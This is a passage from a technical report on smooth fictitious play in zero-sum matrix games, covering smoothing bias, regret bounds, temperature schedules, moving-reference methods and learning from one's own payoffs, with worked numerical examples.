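| 10 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.929 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.386 | 0.311 |
| 0.1 | 0.3325 | 0.3341 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.333325 | 0.333341 | 0.0046 |

At τ = 0.1 the average payoff is 0.0008 below the value, and the gap is nearly 60 times as large as this shortfall. At τ = 0.01 the gap is almost 600 times as large as the shortfall.

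### Why the payoff moves less than the gap

The two players' errors push the average payoff in opposite directions. At τ = 1 the column player's strategy is not optimal, and the best row earns 0.379 against it, which is 0.045 more than the value. But the row player also puts probability on worse rows and so earns 0.063 less than the best row would. The average payoff is therefore 0.018 below the value. At τ = 0.1 the corresponding amounts are 0.0213 and 0.0221, which almost cancel. The two errors don't cancel in the gap, because it is the sum of what each player could gain.

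When the saddle point is fully mixed, meaning that both players use all their actions, there is an exact formula for what remains. Let (x\*, y\*) now stand for the saddle point of the original game. Every row earns v against y\*, and every column costs v against x\*, so xᵀAy\*, x\*ᵀAy and x\*ᵀAy\* all equal v. Multiplying out then gives

(x − x\*)ᵀA(y − y\*) = xᵀAy − v − v + v = xᵀAy − v.

The shift in the payoff is a product of the two players' deviations from the saddle point, so the payoff does not change if only one player deviates.

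The size of the errors follows from the soft-max formula, in which the payoffs of two actions differ by τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, row 1's payoff exceeds row 2's by 6(y₁ − 1/3), and at a low temperature the row player uses row 1 about half as often as row 2. So 6(y₁ − 1/3) is close to −τ log 2, and y₁ is about 0.116τ below 1/3. By the column player's equation, x₁ is about 0.116τ above 1/3. The shift is 6 times the product of these errors, or about −0.080τ², which gives the 0.0008 in the table at τ = 0.1.

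The same holds in any game with a unique saddle point. The distance to the saddle point is at most κ(A) times the gap, and the gap is at most proportional to τ, so the product of the two errors is at most of order τ². If the saddle point leaves some actions unused, those actions do strictly worse than the others against it. Their soft-max probabilities shrink exponentially as τ falls, so they soon contribute less than the τ² term. If the saddle point is a single row against a single column, the whole shift shrinks exponentially.

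The regularised value v_τ differs from the average payoff by τ(H(x) − H(y)), which is of order τ unless the two saddle-point strategies have the same entropy. In the example, both strategies are (1/3, 2/3), so their entropies are equal and v_τ looks as accurate as the average payoff in the last two rows of the table. In general, the average payoff is the better estimate of v at low temperatures.

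### Which player loses

In the example, the row player's average payoff is slightly below v at low temperatures and above v at high ones. As τ grows, both players approach an even mixture and the payoff approaches 1/2, the average of the four entries. The payoff equals v at τ = 1/log 2, or about 1.44, where the row player mixes evenly and the column player uses column 1 a third of the time. The gap at that temperature is still 1/3, so an average payoff equal to the value is no evidence that the players are near a saddle point.

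In a two-by-two game with a fully mixed saddle point, comparing one entry of A with v shows which player loses from the smoothing at low temperatures. This is the entry where the actions that the two players use more often at the saddle point meet. If it is above v, the row player loses, and if it is below v, the column player does. In the example, both players favour their second action, and the entry there is 1, which is above v = 1/3, so the row player loses. If either player's saddle-point strategy gives both actions equal probability, that player has no favoured action and the τ² term is zero.

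These results describe what happens as τ becomes small in a given game. At a fixed τ, the worst-case bound can be much closer to the actual shift. Suppose there is one column and a thousand rows, of which one pays 0.542 and the others pay nothing, so the value is 0.542. At τ = 0.1 the row player plays the good row only 18% of the time and averages 0.1, so the shift is 4.4τ, the largest that a thousand actions allow. At τ = 0.02 the shift is about a billionth. A user who doesn't know how close together the payoffs are can't tell which of these cases applies, and should rely on the bounds max_i (Ay)_i and min_j (Aᵀx)_j, since v always lies between them.

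### The average payoff of actual play

So far the payoff has been xᵀAy, the average when the two players draw their actions independently from x and y. In repeated play, x and y are often the frequencies of past actions, and the actual payments can have a quite different average. Sorin gives an example in the game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose value is 1/2. If play alternates between row 1 against column 2 and row 2 against column 1, both players' frequencies approach (1/2, 1/2), the saddle point, but every payment is 0. If it alternates between row 1 against column 1 and row 2 against column 2, the frequencies are the same and every payment is 1.

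Smooth fictitious play removes this difference in the long run because the players draw their actions independently. Given the history, the expected payoff in a round is p(y)ᵀAq(x). Deviations from this expectation have mean zero and are bounded, so their average goes to zero with probability one. The replies p(y) and q(x) converge to the soft-max equilibrium by the Lyapunov argument. The average payoff therefore converges to the payoff at that equilibrium, which is 0.3325 in the example at τ = 0.1.

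The average payment converges slowly. Payments in the example range from −1 to 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per round at the equilibrium. After 10,000 rounds, random draws alone give this average a standard error of 0.013, about 17 times the shift that smoothing causes. Computing xᵀAy from the final strategies avoids this noise.

The independence is also easy to break by accident. If two programs use the same random number in each round to pick their actions, each program's action frequencies still converge to the soft-max equilibrium, but the programs nearly always choose their first actions together and their second actions together. In the example at τ = 0.1, the average payment would be 1.60, almost five times the value.

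Ordinary fictitious play has no random draws, but its average payment converges to v all the same. Rivière proved this in 1997, and Sorin gives the short argument. Let U_i(t) be the total that row i would have earned against the column player's first t actions, and let i_t be the row that the row player used in round t. The payment in round t is U_i(t) − U_i(t − 1) for i = i_t. Adding up T rounds and regrouping the terms gives the total

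U_{i_T}(T) + Σ [U_{i_t}(t) − U_{i_{t+1}}(t)],

where the sum runs over the first T − 1 rounds. Row i_{t+1} is a best reply to the first t actions, so no bracket is positive. The row player's average payoff is thus at most the largest U_i(T)/T, which converges to v by Robinson's theorem. The column player's totals give the opposite bound.

Half of this argument needs no assumption about the opponent. A player who uses fictitious play never averages more than a best reply to the opponent's past frequencies would earn against those frequencies. *Belief Affirming* (Monderer, Samet and Sela, 1997) studies how closely the player's average payoff matches this expected payoff. In continuous time, Sorin shows that the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does. In discrete time, it may not shrink at all.

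### When the opponent does not follow the rule

*Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) repeats a standard example in the same game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The column player alternates between the two columns. The row player uses fictitious play, starting from a belief of (1/3, 2/3), and always expects the column that has just become more frequent, but the column player then chooses the other one. The row player earns nothing in any round, although using either row throughout would have earned an average of 1/2 per round.

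This shortfall is the player's average regret:

regret = max_i (Aȳ)_i − ū,

where ȳ is the frequency of the opponent's actions and ū is the player's own average payoff. The first term is what the best fixed action would have earned against the same sequence of actions.

A player could avoid the danger by using the saddle-point strategy in every round, which secures v. But *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) points out that in a symmetric zero-sum game, where v is zero, this strategy may win nothing even against an opponent who plays badly, and never wins anything if it uses every action. Suppose the column player in this report's example game always chooses column 1. The saddle-point strategy still earns 1/3, while row 1 earns 3. A player using smooth fictitious play at τ = 1 soon averages 2.93.

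In these terms, the guarantee that Fudenberg and Levine gave for smooth fictitious play is that regret stays small against every opponent. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions, Part II* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) has a proof that takes a few lines in continuous time. Let y be the frequency of the opponent's actions so far, u the player's average payoff so far, and b whatever mixture the opponent is using at the moment. With time on a logarithmic scale, as before,

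ẏ = b − y
u̇ = pᵀAb − u,

where p = p(y) is the player's soft-max reply. Let L(y) be the log-sum-exp of the payoffs Ay, and follow the difference w = L(y) − u. The derivative of L with respect to the payoffs is the soft-max reply itself, so L changes at the rate pᵀA(b − y), and

ẇ = pᵀAb − pᵀAy − pᵀAb + u = u − pᵀAy.

The opponent's current choice b has dropped out. The soft-max reply earns pᵀAy = L(y) − τH(p), so

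ẇ = −w + τH(p) ≤ −w + τ log n.

It follows that w is at most τ log n plus a term that shrinks like e^(−t). The best fixed action's average, max_i (Ay)_i, is never above L(y). In the long run, then,

u ≥ max_i (Ay)_i − τ log n ≥ v − τ log n.

The final bound equals the lower bound on the payoff at the soft-max equilibrium. The row player can secure it without the opponent's cooperation and without knowing anything about the opponent's payoffs or reasoning. The only condition on the opponent is that they cannot see the row player's random draw before acting.

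With discrete rounds, each step adds a small error because L is curved. *Conditional Universal Consistency* bounds the increase in a smoothed version of the regret round by round, and the error in round t is of order 1/t. For the soft-max reply, the expected average regret after T rounds is at most

τ log n + R²(1 + log T)/(2τT),

where R is the range of A. In the example at τ = 0.1, the first term is 0.069. The second is 0.08 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Lowering τ during play can remove the first term as well, if it happens slowly enough.

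The sharp bound τW((n−1)/e) on a soft-max player's loss, which replaced τ log n earlier, does not replace it here because it applies only when the opponent's frequencies have settled. A patient opponent can cause a larger loss by changing them. Take the game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, at τ = 0.01. The column player alternates for a very long time, which keeps the row player's mixture close to even, and then uses column 1 for a further 5% of that time. The row player's mixture takes time to shift toward row 1. By the end, the average regret is about 0.0067, which is close to τ log 2 = 0.0069 and more than twice the 0.0028 given by the sharp one-player bound.

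When there are too many actions to make computing a soft-max reply practical, a player can get a similar guarantee by comparing two actions at a time. In a variant that Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin describe, the actions form a connected network. Each round, the player picks a random neighbour of the action just used and compares the two actions' payoffs against the opponent's past frequencies. If all actions have the same number of neighbours, the player always switches when the neighbour is better, and switches with probability exp(−shortfall/τ) when it is worse. If the opponent's frequencies stayed fixed, the player would eventually use each action with its soft-max probability. A low enough temperature again makes the long-run regret as small as the player likes.

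Small regret is a modest standard because it compares the player only with fixed actions. *Conditional Universal Consistency* notes that a player facing an opponent who strictly alternates can meet this standard by winning only half the time, though anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round. The paper's remedy is to sort past rounds into categories, for example by the opponent's previous action, and run smooth fictitious play separately in each. The player then wins nearly every round against the alternating opponent. The paper also warns that regret takes the opponent's actions as given, so it does not account for how the opponent might have responded to different play. In a zero-sum game, this does not affect the guarantee of v − τ log n.

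### From regret to the gap

When both players have small regret, their average strategies must be close to a saddle point in the sense of the gap. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' frequencies and ū the average payment. The row player's regret is max_i (Aȳ)_i − ū, and the column player's is ū − min_j (Aᵀx̄)_j. Adding them removes ū:

row player's regret + column player's regret = max_i (Aȳ)_i − min_j (Aᵀx̄)_j.

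The right-hand side is the gap of the pair (x̄, ȳ). If each regret is at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε. The average payment ū is also within ε of the value v, because v ≤ max_i (Aȳ)_i ≤ ū + ε, and the column player's regret bound gives ū ≤ v + ε. These bounds don't require ū to equal x̄ᵀAȳ, so they hold even when the players' actions are correlated.

A second proof that smooth fictitious play converges uses regret bounds instead of a Lyapunov function for the pair. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses this approach to bound the number of rounds. The soft-max reply to past frequencies is the same as exponential weights, a method from computer science that multiplies each action's weight after every round by an exponential of its payoff. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a temperature that falls like 1/√t, its average regret after T rounds is of order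 √(log n / T). Two such players therefore reach a gap of ε in on the order of log(n + m)/ε² rounds. This guarantee applies to the strategies averaged over all rounds, whereas the bound of Faizal and colleagues applies to the latest strategies at a fixed temperature.

The converse is false, because one player's regret can be negative. In Sorin's first sequence, where every payment is 0, the row player has a regret of 1/2 and the column player a regret of −1/2. These regrets sum to a gap of zero, and the frequencies are at the saddle point, but the row player's average payoff is 1/2 below the value.

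## Lowering the temperature to zero: which equilibrium is reached and at what cost

At a fixed temperature, the process usually stops short of a saddle point, and lowering τ brings it closer. In a game with many saddle points, the soft-max equilibrium approaches the one with the largest total entropy as τ goes to zero.

### The saddle point with the most entropy

Let (x_τ, y_τ) be the soft-max equilibrium at temperature τ, and let (x\*, y\*) be any saddle point of the original game. The soft-max equilibrium is the saddle point of the altered payoff G(x, y) = xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y), and its value there is v_τ, so

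G(x\*, y_τ) ≤ v_τ ≤ G(x_τ, y\*).

The strategy x\* earns at least v against anything, and y\* never pays more than v on average. Putting these two facts into the outer terms gives

v + τH(x\*) − τH(y_τ) ≤ v_τ ≤ v + τH(x_τ) − τH(y\*).

Comparing the two ends and dividing by τ leaves

H(x_τ) + H(y_τ) ≥ H(x\*) + H(y\*).

At every positive temperature τ, the soft-max equilibrium has at least as much total entropy as any saddle point. The gap is at most τ(log n + log m), so it vanishes as τ falls to zero, and any limit of the soft-max equilibria is a saddle point. By continuity, this limit has at least as much entropy as any other saddle point. Only one saddle point can have the maximum entropy, because mixtures of optimal strategies are also optimal and entropy is strictly concave. The soft-max equilibria therefore converge to that saddle point. Any optimal x can be paired with any optimal y,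 so each player's strategy converges to the highest-entropy strategy among that player's optimal strategies.

Hofbauer and Hopkins describe the extreme case, in which all strategies have the same value and the rest point maximises the perturbation function. The proof above also works for other regularisers that are finite on the optimal strategies. The quadratic penalty, for example, selects the optimal strategies with the smallest sum of squares.

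In Moon's three-column game, the row player's optimal strategies run from p = 1/4 to p = 3/4, and the soft-max equilibrium tends to p = 1/2 as τ falls to zero. Even mixing is not always optimal. The game with rows (0.5, 0, 0.3) and (0, 2, 0.3) has value 0.3. The column player's only optimal strategy is column 3, and the row player can play row 1 with any probability p from 0.6 to 0.85. The limit is p = 0.6, the optimal strategy nearest to an even mixture. Convergence is slow, with p = 0.714 at τ = 0.1, 0.683 at τ = 0.01 and 0.614 at τ = 0.001, but all three values are already optimal for the row player, so the slowness does not reduce the payoff that player can guarantee.

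### How fast the errors shrink

The gap at the soft-max equilibrium is τ times H(x) − H_∞(x) + H(y) − H_∞(y). As τ falls, the strategies converge to the entropy-maximising saddle point, so gap/τ converges to the value of this sum there. In the example game, both players end at (1/3, 2/3). Each player contributes 0.6365 − 0.4055 = 0.231, so the limit of gap/τ is 0.462.

When each player mixes evenly over the actions that remain in use, the limit is zero and the gap shrinks faster than τ. In Moon's game, the gap is 0.035 at τ = 0.1 and about 0.000002 at τ = 0.02.

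The average payoff approaches v faster than τ falls in every fixed game, including games with many saddle points. Subtracting τH(x_τ) − τH(y_τ) from the earlier bounds on v_τ gives

−τ[H(x_τ) − H(x\*)] ≤ x_τᵀAy_τ − v ≤ τ[H(y_τ) − H(y\*)].

If (x\*, y\*) is the entropy-maximising saddle point, both brackets go to zero, so the shift divided by τ does too. In the example at τ = 0.1, the bounds are −0.00082 and −0.00076, and the actual shift is −0.00079.

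### Choosing τ for a target gap

Suppose the target in the example is a gap of ε = 0.05. The general bound τ(log n + log m) guarantees this gap at τ = 0.036, and the sharp bound for two-by-two games guarantees it at τ = 0.090. Dividing the target by the limit ratio gives an estimate of τ = 0.05/0.462 = 0.108, and the gap at that temperature is just under 0.05. In games that need mixing, the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/τ², so running at 0.108 takes about a ninth as many rounds as running at 0.036.

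A user who has not solved the game doesn't know the limit ratio, but can measure the gap and adjust τ. Starting at τ = 1, the example settles at a gap of 0.311. If the gap were exactly proportional to τ, lowering τ to 0.161 would reduce it to the target of 0.05. The gap there is actually 0.073, and scaling τ again in the same way gives 0.110, where the gap is 0.0503. One more small reduction is enough. Aiming slightly below the target is sensible because the run will stop a little before V reaches zero.

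### One temperature, stages or a steady decline

The simplest schedule uses a single temperature τ, chosen in advance. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* sets τ in proportion to ε and shows that the final strategies have a gap of at most ε after about 1/ε iterations. Its method, a form of optimistic multiplicative weights, can safely take larger steps than smooth best-response dynamics, which need about 1/ε² iterations.

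To lower the temperature in stages, the user runs the process at one temperature, then lowers it and restarts from the last answer. The process converges from every starting point, so a poor early stage cannot prevent a later one from converging. The last answer is also a good starting point. In the example, when τ drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the soft-max equilibrium for τ = 0.1 has V = 0.005, compared with 0.93 for the even pair. If every stage halves τ and cuts the error by a similar factor, each stage takes about four times as many rounds as the one before, and all the earlier stages together take only about a third as many rounds as the last. The earlier stages also provide the measurements of gap/τ needed to choose the final temperature.

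The third option is to lower τ continuously. V now changes for a second reason, because τ appears in its definition. Each log-sum-exp is a maximum of payoff plus τ times entropy, so by the envelope theorem its derivative with respect to τ is the entropy of the reply. The derivative of V is therefore H(p) + H(q) − H(x) − H(y). When τ falls at the rate |τ̇|,

V̇ ≤ −V + |τ̇|[H(x) + H(y) − H(p) − H(q)] ≤ −V + |τ̇|(log n + log m).

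The last term increases V, but τ can fall by at most its starting value over the whole run. The −V term makes each contribution decay as e^(−t), so V goes to zero. Since the true gap is at most V + τ(log n + log m), it also goes to zero in continuous time for any smooth decline of τ to zero.

Exact best replies close the gap in continuous time too, as Sorin's short proof showed, but slow cooling also determines which saddle point the strategies reach. The distance from the current soft-max equilibrium is controlled by V/τ, so V has to shrink faster than τ. The inequality ensures this if |τ̇|/τ goes to zero, as it does for τ = 1/t. The strategies then converge to the entropy-maximising saddle point. If τ falls exponentially, the gap still closes, but the inequality no longer guarantees which saddle point the process approaches.

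With discrete steps, the temperature must fall much more slowly. At low temperatures, the largest stable step in a game with no pure equilibrium is about 2τ²/ω², where ω/τ is the speed of rotation near the rest point. With steps of 1/k in round k, τ must therefore stay above ω/√(2k), or 0.94/√k in the example. Close to that limit, old errors shrink more slowly than τ. In the linearised process, setting τ = ω/√k is enough to make them shrink as fast as τ.

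The user seldom knows ω, but it is at most R/2, where R is the range of A. That suggests a temperature of R/(2√k), or 2/√k in the example. At this temperature, the same linear analysis predicts a gap of about 0.92/√k, about half the 1.9/√k of ordinary fictitious play. This estimate assumes that players move towards the full soft-max mixed strategy. If they sample single actions from it instead, the sampling adds noise of a similar size.

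In games with changing states, the equilibrium can also move because the estimated payoffs change. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) avoids bounding that movement by comparing the players' strategies with an artificial sequence of strategies that takes small gradient steps. The step size limits how fast this sequence moves.

### Cooling during repeated play

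A player facing an unknown opponent can also lower τ from round to round. Faure and Benaïm call this vanishingly smooth fictitious play. They prove that average regret goes to zero against every opponent if the temperature in round n is at least n^(−ν) for some fixed ν below 1. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out that the result doesn't need the common doubling trick, which restarts a procedure with new settings over longer and longer blocks of rounds.

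The condition on ν matters, as Faure and Benaïm show by setting τ = 1/n against the alternating column player who defeats fictitious play, with the same game and starting belief. The difference between the probabilities the row player assigns to the two columns shrinks like 1/n, but so does the temperature, so the row player's reply never returns to an even mix. The row player wins with probability 0.417 in odd rounds and 0.339 in even ones, which gives a long-run regret of 0.122 per round. If τ falls more slowly, the difference becomes small relative to τ and the regret disappears.

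If both players use such a rule, the gap of their frequencies goes to zero, because the gap is the sum of their regrets. But if the temperature falls faster than 1/√n in a game that requires mixed strategies, the step of 1/n eventually exceeds the local limit. The frequencies still approach the saddle point, but the players' replies can keep oscillating between actions, much as in ordinary fictitious play.

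In continuous time, a temperature of 1/t causes no such loss. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007), in *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, found this temperature inside the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which actions that earn more than average become more common:

ẋ_i = x_i[(Ay)_i − xᵀAy].

Dividing by x_i shows that log x_i grows at the rate (Ay)_i, minus a term that is the same for every row. If every row starts with equal probability, x_i is therefore proportional to exp(t(Aȳ)_i), where ȳ is the opponent's average strategy up to time t. This is the soft-max reply to ȳ at temperature 1/t. Unequal starting probabilities add log x_i(0) to the exponent, but this term matters less as t grows.

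The same equation bounds the regret. Integrating (Ay)_i − xᵀAy from 0 to t gives log(x_i(t)/x_i(0)), which is at most log n if x(0) is uniform, so average regret is at most (log n)/t whatever the opponent does. The alternating opponent succeeds in discrete time because each round changes t(Aȳ)_i by a fixed amount before the player can react, whereas in continuous time the player reacts as the payoffs accumulate.

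Hofbauer and colleagues show that when both players follow the replicator dynamics in a zero-sum game, the time averages of their strategies converge to the set of saddle points. The current strategies generally do not converge to it, and in the game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) they keep oscillating around the saddle point. The best-response equations use logarithmic time, in which a temperature of 1/t falls exponentially. This is too fast for the earlier argument to guarantee that the players track the soft-max equilibrium.

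### Keeping τ fixed and moving the reference

Entropy pulls each strategy towards an even mixture, and this pull causes the smoothing bias. Another way to remove the bias is to change what the strategy is pulled towards. Give the row player a reference strategy r and replace τH(x) by −τKL(x‖r). The reply becomes

x_i = r_i exp((Ay)_i/τ) / Σ_k r_k exp((Ay)_k/τ),

and the column player has a reference s in the same way. If r and s are even, these are the ordinary soft-max replies. Once the players reach the equilibrium for r and s, it becomes the new reference, and they solve again at the same τ. At a saddle point where every action has positive probability, all of a player's actions earn the same, so the reply equals the reference and nothing pulls the players away.

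Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that each update brings the players closer to every saddle point, and identify the procedure as a form of the classical proximal-point method. In a matrix game, the proof starts from the formula for the reply. Let (x′, y′) be the new equilibrium, so that

τ log(x′_i/r_i) = (Ay′)_i + a constant.

Multiply by x\*_i − x′_i, add over the rows, and do the same for the column player. The terms x′ᵀAy′ cancel, leaving

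τ[D(old) − D(new) − KL(x′‖r) − KL(y′‖s)] = x\*ᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy\*,

where D is the sum of the two players' KL divergences of (x\*, y\*) from the reference. The right-hand side is at least v − v = 0, so D falls unless the reference stays where it is.

The table follows this procedure in the example at τ = 1, starting from even references and solving each equilibrium fully.

| Updates | x₁ | y₁ | Divergence D | Gap |
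|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.038 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.305 | 0.327 | 0.0019 | 0.124 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.0002 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.337 | 0.332 | 0.00003 | 0.010 |

After eight updates, the gap is 0.010. At τ = 1, the best-response process cuts a small error a hundredfold in about 22 steps, so computing eight equilibria takes about 180 steps. Reaching the same gap with a uniform reference requires τ ≈ 0.022, and at that temperature cutting the error even tenfold takes about 17,500 steps.

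The procedure still lowers the temperature in one sense. Each update adds (Ay′)_i/τ to log x_i, so after K updates from the uniform strategy, x is the soft-max reply, at temperature τ/K, to the average of the opponent's K equilibrium strategies. This resembles the replicator dynamics, except that each update responds to the opponent's new strategy rather than the old one, so the strategies spiral inwards instead of circling.

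Cooling leads to the most even saddle point, but a moving reference need not. If all entries of A are equal, for example, every pair of strategies is a saddle point and the reference never moves, whereas cooling leads to even mixing from any start.

Solving each equilibrium doesn't require best-response dynamics. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduce magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference is a "magnet". Each step makes the new x_i proportional to

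[x_i · r_i^(τβ) · exp(β(Ay)_i)]^(1/(1+τβ)).

If the step size β is at most τ/L², where L is the largest absolute entry of A, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of 1 + τβ per step. With the largest allowed β, the upper bound on the number of steps needed again grows as 1/τ², so a method that can keep τ high has a large advantage.

A very high τ is also inefficient, because the reference then moves little at each update. In the example, small errors shrink by a factor of √(1 + ω²/τ²) per update, which is 1.67 at τ = 1 and only 1.01 at τ = 10. Yu and colleagues also found, in two small poker games, that the remaining gap under a fixed computing budget was largest at very low and very high regularisation. They attribute the larger gap at low regularisation to sampling noise.

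### Noise, stale references and changing payoffs

The main objection to lowering the temperature is noise. Yu and colleagues trained players of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, from sampled hands while lowering the regularisation linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. The gap fell at first, then rose again as the regularisation became small, even when they reduced the learning rate to zero. Their conclusion that annealing is inherently unstable under sampling is too strong for a test of one game with linear schedules, because Faure and Benaïm's rule works with randomly drawn actions. But that rule uses the payoff of every action, and a low temperature makes it harder for a player to explore actions whose payoffs are unknown.

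According to *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025), a suitable learning rate also becomes hard to choose as the regularisation shrinks. The paper finds that updating the reference improves results in Kuhn poker.

Schedules that are proven to converge can also be extremely slow. For games with continuous actions, *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics for Continuous Multi-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that an annealed process converges to an equilibrium of the original game with an error of order log log t / log t. That expression falls only from 0.19 to 0.12 between t = one million and t = one trillion.

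A moving reference requires a choice of how often to update it. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares a snapshot renewed every K steps with a running average of past strategies. A snapshot lags by K/2 steps on average but by up to K, whereas the lag of a steady running average stays about constant. In training runs with neural networks, strategies collapsed when the largest lag was too long. At an average lag of 100 steps, this happened in 10 of 40 runs with snapshots and in none with the running average. Halving the interval between snapshots removes most of the difference, so the result is mainly a warning about how to set K.

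If the pull towards the running average is too strong, the strategy and its average can converge to each other before reaching a saddle point. This left a gap of around 0.1 in some of Savcı's larger matrix games, where the same algorithm with no pull reached a gap of about 10⁻⁷. Savcı proves that the method converges from nearby starting points, but only conjectures that it converges from every starting point when the pull is weak.

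Yu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that some saddle point uses every action and that each regularised game is solved exactly. Their practical algorithm, which trains neural networks with a limited number of steps between updates, has no convergence guarantee. It did better than magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but its advantages in liar's dice and Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero.

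In *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, Zhang and Stella (2026) object to both approaches because each adds settings that are hard to tune, especially when the payoffs change during learning. A reference chosen for the old payoffs can then pull the players in the wrong direction. Zhang and Stella instead use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which shift probability towards actions that earn more than the player's current average and need no temperature. In their rock-paper-scissors game with drifting payoffs, these dynamics stayed closer to the equilibrium than regularised replicator dynamics.

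Removing the temperature has drawbacks here too. Without noise, Zhang and Stella's inequality implies that the possible gains shrink like 1/t, whereas V shrinks exponentially at a fixed temperature. With noisy payoffs, the rule is also biased, because it includes chance gains above the average but leaves out chance losses below it. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise and does not vanish as the steps get smaller.

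## Learning from one's own payoffs alone

Soft-max replies depend on what each action would earn, which the players have so far mostly calculated from the matrix A and the opponent's strategy or past actions. In this section they see neither. Each player picks an action in each round, observes only its own payoff, and may not even know that there is an opponent.

Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, point out that players need the payoff matrix and the opponent's actions only to estimate each action's average payoff. A player can also estimate those averages from experience.

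### Two coupled updates

The row player keeps a mixed strategy x and a list û of estimated payoffs, one for each row. In every round the player

1. draws a row i from x and receives a payoff r;
2. replaces û_i by û_i + α(r − û_i), leaving the other estimates alone;
3. replaces x by x + β(s − x), where s is the soft-max reply to û.

The column player does the same with the payoff −r. The step sizes are α for the estimates and β for the strategy. Suppose the players in the example game start with even mixtures and estimates of zero, and in the first round they play row 1 and column 2. The row player receives −1. With α = 0.1, the row player's estimates become (−0.1, 0), and at τ = 0.1 the soft-max reply to them is (0.27, 0.73). With β = 0.001, x₁ falls only from 0.5 to 0.4998.

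If the opponent's strategy never changes, the estimates settle around the true averages and x approaches the soft-max reply. Leslie and Collins contrast this with an older approach in which payoffs change the strategy directly. In that approach, the only randomness comes from the strategy itself and fades as the strategy gets close to a single action. The players can therefore get stuck at a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium.

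### Dividing by the action's probability

The estimate of an action's payoff changes only when the player uses that action, so on average it moves towards the true payoff at speed αx_i. Correcting the estimate for an action used 1% of the time takes about a hundred times as many rounds as for an action used every round.

The remedy is to replace the step α with α/x_i. The player updates the estimate for action i with probability x_i, so dividing the step by x_i makes every estimate move at the same average speed. Faizal and colleagues credit the idea to a later paper by Leslie and Collins, *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005).

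The correction makes the estimates noisier. With α = 0.001, an action played with probability 0.01 is updated about once in a hundred rounds, and each update moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the payoff received, so a single unusual payoff has a large effect. The variance of the update grows like 1/x_i as the probability x_i goes to zero. If α/x_i exceeds 1, the estimate overshoots the payoff just received.

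### Why the estimates must move faster

An estimate averages payoffs from recent rounds, so it reflects the opponent's strategy from a short while ago. In games that require mixed strategies, the players' strategies circle the rest point, and responding to an out-of-date strategy pushes them outwards.

Let k = α/β, and suppose the players use the division. Measured in the strategies' own time, the estimates lag by about 1/k. The strategies rotate at speed ω/τ, so the lag adds an outward push of about ω²/(τ²k), against an inward pull of 1. Linearising the equations for the strategies and the estimates together gives the exact condition for stability when the steps are small:

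k + 2 + 1/k > ω²/τ².

In the example at τ = 1, the right-hand side is 1.9 and any ratio works. At τ = 0.1 it is 178, so the estimates must move about 176 times as fast as the strategies, and at τ = 0.01 about 17,800 times as fast. Without the division, the required ratio at τ = 0.1 is about 440, because the less-used action's estimate lags more.

Leslie and Collins let β/α go to zero, with both step sizes meeting the same conditions on their sums as in smooth fictitious play. They can then use Vivek Borkar's theory of processes on two time scales to treat the estimates as accurate in the long run. The strategies follow the smooth best-response dynamics and converge to the soft-max equilibrium with probability one.

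The two players can use different step sizes. Leslie and Collins prove convergence even when one player's strategy moves on a slower time scale than the other's, as long as neither player is "reckless", meaning that each player's estimates must move faster than that player's own strategy.

The theorem may take a long time to become relevant. With α = k^(−0.7) and β = 1/k in round k, the ratio α/β is k^0.3, which reaches 176 only after about 30 million rounds.

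The stability condition stays the same if k is replaced by 1/k, so very slow estimates also work. The difficulty arises when estimates and strategies move at similar speeds. In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, the players keep no separate strategy and always draw actions from the soft-max reply to their estimates, which is the opposite extreme from the two-time-scale method. The strategies again converge to the soft-max equilibrium with probability one in two-player zero-sum games.

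This works because of the division. When the column player uses the mixture q, the row player's estimates û move on average in the direction Aq − û. If a belief y moves in the direction q − y at the same speed, then Ay moves in the direction Aq − Ay, so any difference between û and Ay shrinks to zero. The estimates therefore behave like payoffs against a belief that follows the smooth best-response dynamics, although the player never calculates that belief. Coucheney and colleagues note that without the division, each estimate's speed is multiplied by its action's probability. The estimates then generally do not correspond to a single belief.

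### How many rounds the guarantees require

These convergence theorems assume a fixed temperature and give no rate. Chen and colleagues prove a rate for the rule without the division. They assume payoffs between −1 and 1 and keep β/α at a small constant instead of letting it go to zero. With constant steps, their bound on the expected regularised gap V falls geometrically to a floor that is proportional to the step sizes for fixed β/α. With steps that shrink like 1/k, the bound shrinks like 1/T after T rounds. Reaching a regularised gap of ε at a fixed temperature therefore takes about 1/ε rounds.

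The true gap is harder, because the smoothing bias forces τ to shrink in proportion to ε. The constants in the bound depend on the smallest probability that any action can have. Soft-max replies guarantee only

1 / ((N − 1)exp(2/τ) + 1),

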